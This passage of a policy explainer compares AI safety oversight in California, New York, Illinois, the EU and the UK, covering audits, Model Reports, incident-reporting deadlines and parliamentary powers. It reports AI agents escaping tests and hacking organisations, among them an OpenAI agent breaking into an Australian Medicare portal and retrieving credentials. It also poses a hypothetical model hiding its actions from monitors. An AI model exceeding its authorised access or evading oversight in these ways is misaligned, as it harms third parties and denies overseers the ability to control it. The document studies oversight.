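| Express power to pass summaries on | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

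California and New York both considered requiring audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that one draft would have required an annual audit from 2030, with a short summary for the attorney general. New York's original bill contained a similar requirement. Neither requirement became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although the expert group Newsom had appointed to advise California recommended outside audits.

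### What an Illinois auditor can see

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor must assess the developer's compliance with the entire section of the act that covers the framework, the published reports, the confidential summaries and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor at Heron's developer should therefore be able to read the 80-page review and judge whether the paragraph sent to the state summarized it fairly. No official in any of the three states has an express right to do this.

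The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, what it did wrong, and how good its internal controls are. The report must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a short summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

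When the state's emergency agency or attorney general asks for the report, the act provides for access "with redactions", so the best-informed outsider is the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but these rules don't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

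A developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions make sense for material that would help a competitor or a terrorist, but an auditor without notes will struggle to write a detailed report, or to defend one if the developer disputes it.

The Illinois audits are also narrower than METR's review, which assessed whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check companies against their own standards. If Heron's developer had set its warning level at 90, an auditor could report full compliance even though that level was far too high.

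Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first audit reports can't appear before 2028. That is a long wait, given how much Anthropic's conclusion about its own research changed between August and November 2026.

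### Is disclosure enough?

Critics of SB 53 complain that it sets no safety standard and that nobody checks what companies report. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, and the law would not require the company to reduce it.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* takes a more favourable view, but it overstates what the statute does by describing the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The legislature wrote in its introductory findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but it attached no penalty to this. Developers' enforceable duties are to report, to follow their own frameworks and not to mislead. The attorney general can hold a developer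 to withholding any model above a certain level of risk only if the developer's framework includes that promise.

John Bailey offers a better defence of the law in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, SB 53 covers companies according to how much computing power they used in training, and California's Department of Technology must already reconsider that definition every year. A fixed safety test written into law in 2025 would probably be obsolete by now. But this argument against detailed technical rules doesn't explain why a company should be free to find a serious risk and do nothing about it.

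On the second complaint, the law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York has a clear way yet to verify that developers follow their frameworks. It loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose and buyers decide. Disclosure protects people less well against catastrophic risk, because an investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to buy, while the victims of a terrorist attack carried out with a model's help had no such choice. The public also doesn't see the confidential summaries.

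The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that Michael Chen worked on. It starts from an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose evidence that officials can check and use in later laws.

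This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but only if the evidence reaches people who can use it. Legislators won't learn much from a one-paragraph summary that Cal OES has no duty to review. Singer and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and respond to the prospect of AI automating its own development.

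Some of the report's contributors helped design the approach it defends. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cited in SB 53. Singer's co-author Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar was one of the three people who led that earlier project. Cuéllar later served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The newer report gives his current affiliation as Anthropic and says he completed the work at Carnegie. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has moved to OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read its defence of company-written frameworks with some care, though it also calls for stronger outside verification than Anthropic now faces under Californian law.

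### California's plans for stronger oversight

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 by amending it to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a stricter bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over incidents involving rogue AI and says the order revived parts of the vetoed bill.

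The order also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws should help California find competent auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report. They go well beyond disclosure, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

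- The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Developers would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- They would have to report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors).

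State-set standards and independent testing would address both of the critics' complaints, and testing during training would cover models long before their release. But these are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will largely decide what happens to them.

Officials would need the most information to use the cap on self-improvement sensibly. They would need to know how fast a company's research was accelerating, how much of that acceleration came from AI, and what the company expected from its next models. Anthropic removed much of this evidence from METR's public assessment in November, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to send that evidence to Cal OES.

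## What must developers tell the European Union's AI Office?

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, their full reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. They must also tell the office how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how their later models may differ from it.

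### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also designate other models.

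The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provision that sets out the main duties. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. SB 53 imposes no general duty to reduce risks.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the fact that it follows the Code as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it complies with the Act.

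As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't show which of the smaller companies committed to that chapter, which is optional for those that don't build systemic-risk models. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Meta were not on the list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

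### What goes into a Model Report

Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a Model Report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report must cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and manipulation of large populations. The table shows the report's main contents and what the AI Office might learn about Heron, the imaginary model whose developer could meet California's requirements with one paragraph.

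| Part of the report | What the developer must supply | What it might reveal about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its abilities and tendencies, its training, and how people have used it and will use it | 300 engineers used it for two months with the filters off |
| The risk assessment | All relevant test results, how staff ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples from each | The score of 68, and some of the answers behind it |
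| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed justification for calling the risk acceptable, the safety margin, and what would undermine the justification | Why a score above the warning level of 60 is tolerable with the filters on |
| The safeguards | What they are, whether they withstand attack, and their limitations | The monitoring system missed one in ten dangerous requests |
| Outside evaluation | Any available reports, and why the company chose those evaluators or had none | What the outside laboratory thought of the test |
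| Future development | Plans for the next six months, and anything that materially changes the wider risks | Whether the company will use Heron to build its successor |

Unlike California's summary, the Model Report must contain the argument for the company's conclusion, so an official can check the reasoning for flaws, such as a test that is too easy or filters that work less well than the argument assumes. METR raised objections of this kind in May 2026, which it could not have done if it had received only Anthropic's conclusion.

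The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Heron's developer might write that its justification fails if the filters miss more than 5% of dangerous requests. If they miss 10% in a later test, the developer has to revise the report and can't easily claim that 10% was always acceptable.

The company still chooses its own standard of acceptable risk, although it must justify that standard to the AI Office. Its report must describe how it decided to go ahead, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to mention disagreement like that of the two reviewers who wanted fewer people to have access to Heron. Anthropic's trustees receive internal objections of this kind, but the AI Office would probably have to ask for them.

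Under the Code, the AI Office would receive some of the evidence about faster research that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so a company should address this ability in its report. But the section on future development needs only a "high-level description", so a company might be able to comply without giving a figure as specific as Anthropic's private estimate of just below two.

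### Outside evaluators under the Code

A signatory must have both its own staff and independent outsiders test its model. It can skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee counts as financial dependence, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would qualify. The AI Office has held a workshop on what independence should require, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

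Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the developer includes their reports only as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The developer must either describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is the better safeguard because an evaluator given only three working days, for example, could tell the regulator without going through the company. Under the Code, 20 working days is considered suitable for most evaluations.

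### When the report is due and what it may omit

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires, so it must leave in its trade secrets. Small companies may give less detail.

But the company could send the report on the morning of the release, and the Code doesn't require it to wait for a reply. It may send the full report up to 15 working days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. In that case, it must provide an interim version without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks. For about three weeks, customers could be using Heron while the office had the argument for its safety but not most of the test results behind it.

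Companies must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a near miss or a new use for the model, has materially undermined their justification. If a planned change to a model already on sale requires an update, they must finish the update before making the change. They must also update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

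For unplanned changes, the company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it within five working days of approving it. Because the five days start only at approval, a slow internal decision delays the deadline, as it does under the FDA's 15-day rule.

Developers don't need to write a Model Report for a model that never goes on sale in the EU, however heavily they use it internally. SB 53's confidential summaries do cover internal use, though they may be brief. The public gets less information than the AI Office, because signatories must publish only a summarised version of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from it.

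### The AI Office's powers

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the AI Omnibus, but this did not delay the new powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists four powers over general-purpose models that took effect in August:

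- The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
- It can order corrective measures (Article 93). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases these could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported.
- It can impose fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

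For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. California's is $1 million per violation.

Another regulation took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the regulation's rules on how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The regulation also lets companies respond in writing to preliminary findings in proceedings that may lead to a fine.

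### How the office has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of tests during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered topics including outside evaluation and whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape from. By contrast, when companies share information voluntarily with the British and American institutes, an institute that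 finds an answer inadequate can only ask again.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. It said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is not publicly known to have ordered a model evaluation, restricted a model or fined anyone under these powers.

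IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An investigation would have to address this exemption, and some lawyers think it means the Act does not cover the summer's tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, that the escapes could still count as failures of risk assessment.

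Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale, because the exemption's wording fits a model under development much better than one customers are using. The Code commits OpenAI and Anthropic to assessing risks during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it.

### Can the office keep secrets?

A developer has good reason to worry about sending an unredacted report to a government office. The report may describe how to get around a safeguard, or a training method that rivals would like to copy.

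Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's outside experts have also signed confidentiality declarations. These rules should deter careless officials, but they don't protect against hackers. The Code allows companies to send reports through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, so the security of that channel matters as much as the confidentiality rules.

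Secrecy also makes the office hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether its staff read a Model Report or found a weak argument in it.

### Does it have enough staff?

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit with the new powers had 36 people. The Commission's own figure was similar, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

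The Commission has also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority, and an alert allows the Commission to use its powers. The panel held a special meeting in October on loss of control and on AI systems that improve themselves. Its members have other jobs, mostly in universities, so they can't replace full-time staff.

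METR's eleven-week inquiry at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. As a rough estimate, the unit's 36 people could run about 14 such inquiries at once if they did nothing else. They could investigate a few doubtful reports thoroughly, but not check every claim about four kinds of risk in every report.

### What about companies that don't sign?

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected companies that signed the Code to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. This could make the voluntary Code close to compulsory, which is awkward if Meta is right that parts of it go further than the Act.

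The European Commission replies that companies may prove compliance in other ways. Its *General FAQ* says that signatories earn "increased trust" because they are open about what they do. This is a fair reason to ask them fewer questions, since the AI Office should already have their Model Reports, but a weaker reason to fine them less for the same failure.

Companies that didn't sign the Code may also have an advantage, because they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance but haven't promised to send a Model Report with set contents by the day of release. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the August requests showed that the office expects these companies to have met the Code's standards by another route. Until they answer such requests, the office may know less about them than about the signatories.

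This matters most for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, because a recall would not remove the copies people already had.

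## What happens when findings arrive late or are withheld?

Model Reports and quarterly summaries are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. The same governments set separate deadlines for reporting accidents, most of them much shorter. But a company has to notice an accident and accept that it fits the legal definition before reporting it.

### When does the deadline start?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's limit is 72 hours, starting in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm.

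| Rule | Time limit | Runs from |
|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery |
| New York, critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer's determination that an incident occurred |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
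| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |

New York's deadline runs from when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, according to what Governor Kathy Hochul's office said when she signed the act in December 2025. That starting point matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer notices on 3 March that Heron has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system. The review group argues about whether this counts as an incident and decides on 24 March that it does. New York would get its report by 27 March. California would get one by 18 March if "discovering" means the engineer's observation, or by 8 April if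 it means the group's decision. SB 53 doesn't define the word.

Companies that follow the EU's Code have less room for delay. They must report once they think their model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, even if their investigation is unfinished. The first report can be brief. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

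Each company also decides for itself whether an event qualifies. SB 53 counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

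In the first three cases, somebody has already suffered harm. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and the developer has to judge whether the risk rose "materially". If the developer wrongly decides it did not, the attorney general can sue, but would first have to hear about the incident from someone else.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an experimental model research government spending on medicines. The company used this model only internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

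Two official sources show who knew about the breach and when. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave an account to reporters (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) | The agent gets into the portal |
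| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 18 September | Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, hears of it |
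| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI took about 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. If the 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring. OpenAI found it because the July break-in at Hugging Face had prompted a review of older records. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff.

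*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account, and that it accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A full account is worth waiting for if officials are deciding whom to blame. But Services Australia also had a server to repair, and for those 29 days it didn't know the server had a weakness that someone else might find.

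The account was also inaccurate when it came. OpenAI wrote in the email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Perhaps the company learned more in between, which would be normal in an investigation. If so, the government had gained very little from the delay.

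The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said that Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's choice of address probably added to the delay. The agency's staff treated the email like a tip about a software flaw and spent several days checking that the flaw was real. A call plainly telling the cybersecurity agency that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system would have been much harder to leave until the next daily check.

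### Did any reporting rule apply?

The deadlines in California, New York and the EU probably didn't cover the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and no public evidence shows that the model deceived OpenAI in a way that meets California's fourth definition. New York's law was not yet in force. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, whose five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, but the victim was in Australia and OpenAI had never put the model on the market. The AI Act's exemption for models under development could therefore apply. It could also apply to the escapes that the AI Office is looking into.

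Australia had no law on AI incidents. Its data-breach rules require the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, so they would have applied to Services Australia rather than to the company whose agent broke in. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

OpenAI had only its own standard for deciding what to disclose. Its review also found that its agents had accessed systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. In a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI decided that the incident did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet by the company's own account, the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. The institute would presumably have wanted to know about this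 near miss.

Others told the public about OpenAI's two best-known incidents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced in July that its systems had been broken into, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. Albanese announced the Medicare breach four days before OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig's report of 29 September mentions two more incidents from the summer: a failed attempt to breach the US Department of Education's website and unauthorised copying of public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

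OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so many cases, and a company that searches its old records will report old events. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, but it has not named those organisations.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, but it has not released the review's findings. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). There is no rule or starting date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and the government plans to legislate in 2027. A Reuters story, carried as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,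 create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), makes the outcome sound more settled than it is.

### What can a parliament demand?

The public knows the date of 12 August because Fatima Payman, an Australian senator, asked for the government's correspondence about the breach. Gallagher tabled it on 23 November. OpenAI had said only that it found the activity in mid-August. Payman didn't need the company's consent because the emails were in the government's files, but this also meant she could obtain only what OpenAI had already told officials.

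On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had a week to supply it or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the last day. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, defended all the redactions, repeating the company's November explanation that the material could help other developers. White called the resulting difficulty of checking METR's work "a trade-off". White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

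Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title. He acknowledged the case against publication but said it did not rule out a confidential copy for the committee, which he requested by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic says faster progress across the industry is one of the dangers it wants to avoid. But Byrne is right that the argument is much weaker against a confidential reading, because a committee of MPs is not going to train a rival model.

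Anthropic might reply that it can't enforce a committee's promise of secrecy. Parliamentary privilege protects a committee from lawsuits over what it publishes. In November 2018, the founder of a small software firm that was suing Facebook visited London with internal Facebook documents, which a California court had ordered the parties to keep confidential. The Commons committee on digital affairs ordered him to hand them over, and used its privilege to publish many of them the following month.

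Byrne has so far made only requests, but a Commons committee can formally order people in Britain to appear or produce papers. If they refuse, it can ask the whole House to find them in contempt, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 the House admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. An order might embarrass White, who works in Britain, but Anthropic is based in California, where the committee's orders have no force.

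The AI Security Institute could read the report and advise the MPs. This would address much of Anthropic's concern about leaks, but neither letter proposes it. Other MPs are still trying to find out what the rules are. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter from September 2026, the chair of the science committee asked the government what reporting requirements apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether ministers thought them adequate.

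### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The US Congress has stronger powers over an American company. Its committees can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and a company has no general right to refuse on the ground that the documents contain trade secrets. Defying a subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying one.

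Mowshowitz and others want Congress to subpoena what Anthropic knows about the acceleration of its research, but no committee is publicly known to have done so. Because Congress could publish what it received, a subpoena could help other developers, which is the risk Anthropic cites to the British committee.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Information comes out in a lawsuit mainly through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The state's lawyers can ask for documents that SB 53 doesn't expressly entitle officials to read, such as the internal safety reviews of the agents involved, staff messages about them, and the evidence behind the 27 June advice that the tests did not need to stop.

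The public may wait much longer than the parties to a lawsuit to see a company's internal documents. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and can seal trade secrets even at trial, but evidence used in open court usually becomes public. Zico Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, which outsiders might not otherwise know. But Helen Toner's sworn account of how the board learned about ChatGPT did not reach the jury until May 2026, three and a half years after the launch.

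Discovery also covers only what is relevant to a lawsuit's claims, so California's suit is unlikely to uncover much about biological weapons. OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, and companies often have lawyers run their investigations partly for this reason. If the two sides settle, discovery ends, and most of what the state has read may stay secret.

### Employees who speak up

An employee who has read the review can act much sooner than a court. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or using contracts to silence them, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide a way to raise such concerns anonymously inside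 the company.

An earlier version of California's AI bill extended whistleblower protections to employees in general, but the final version protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

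The two reviewers at Heron's developer who objected to the scale of internal use would qualify for the protection. Most of the 300 engineers who used Heron with its filters off would not, although one of them might well be the first to see it misbehave. METR's team at Anthropic presumably isn't covered either, because contractors and outside evaluators aren't employees of the developer.

California law already protects other employees who report a breach of the law to the government. This protection is limited because an engineer could discover something alarming that breaks no law.

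SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' own reports. The state's public-records law doesn't cover employees' reports, so the public may never learn of a warning sent to the attorney general.

People who leave a company can lose money by talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the agreements after the press found out about them.

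Anthropic requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. This makes it harder for the company to tell the public something very different from what it believes, because any of those employees can compare the unredacted version with the public one, and the company would struggle to trace a leak among so many readers.

In August 2026, comparing the public wording about the pace of research with the private estimate would have shown that the public wording was more reassuring. No employee is publicly known to have pointed this out, and outsiders learned of it from METR in November. Some employees who read both may have thought the public wording was fair. Others may have doubted that SB 53, which doesn't mention the automation of research, would protect them if they reported the difference.

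## Does having outside readers make internal judgment more careful?

A reviewer who expects METR or a regulator to read a safety review might test the model harder and state doubts more plainly. The reviewer might instead write more defensively or avoid tests that could produce bad news. Nobody is publicly known to have measured which happens inside an AI company. But psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how people think when they must justify themselves, and economists have studied what auditors report when someone can check their work.

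### What an audience does to people's thinking

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they make up their minds, because people who have already made a decision tend to defend it. They must not know the audience's views, or they can simply agree with them. The audience also has to care more about how they reached a conclusion than about which one they reached.

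In an earlier experiment, described in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. They promised some participants confidentiality and told the others they would discuss the issues with someone who was liberal, someone who was conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and others did so afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity, so someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored lower than someone who also considered the case for it.

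Participants who expected to explain their opinions to a liberal or a conservative moved those opinions towards that person's. Those who expected to explain them to a stranger reasoned in more complex ways if they had not yet committed themselves. Participants who had already given an opinion and expected to defend it mostly wrote down reasons why they were right.

Reasoning can be complex without being accurate, and the death penalty has no agreed right answer to check it against. A safety reviewer could list many considerations and still misjudge a model. But the finding about commitment fits other research. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A chief executive defending a model that is already on sale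 is in a similar position.

Tetlock said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone. People may also hold their position more firmly or stop trying if they think an audience has no right to question them.

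The timing condition depends on when people learn that they will have to answer for their judgments, which may be long before anyone questions them. METR (2026) published its reviews of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports months after the reports came out. But after two reviews that spring, the staff who drafted the August report had good reason to expect another. That may have made them more careful while they were writing, before Anthropic had a public position to defend.

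### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

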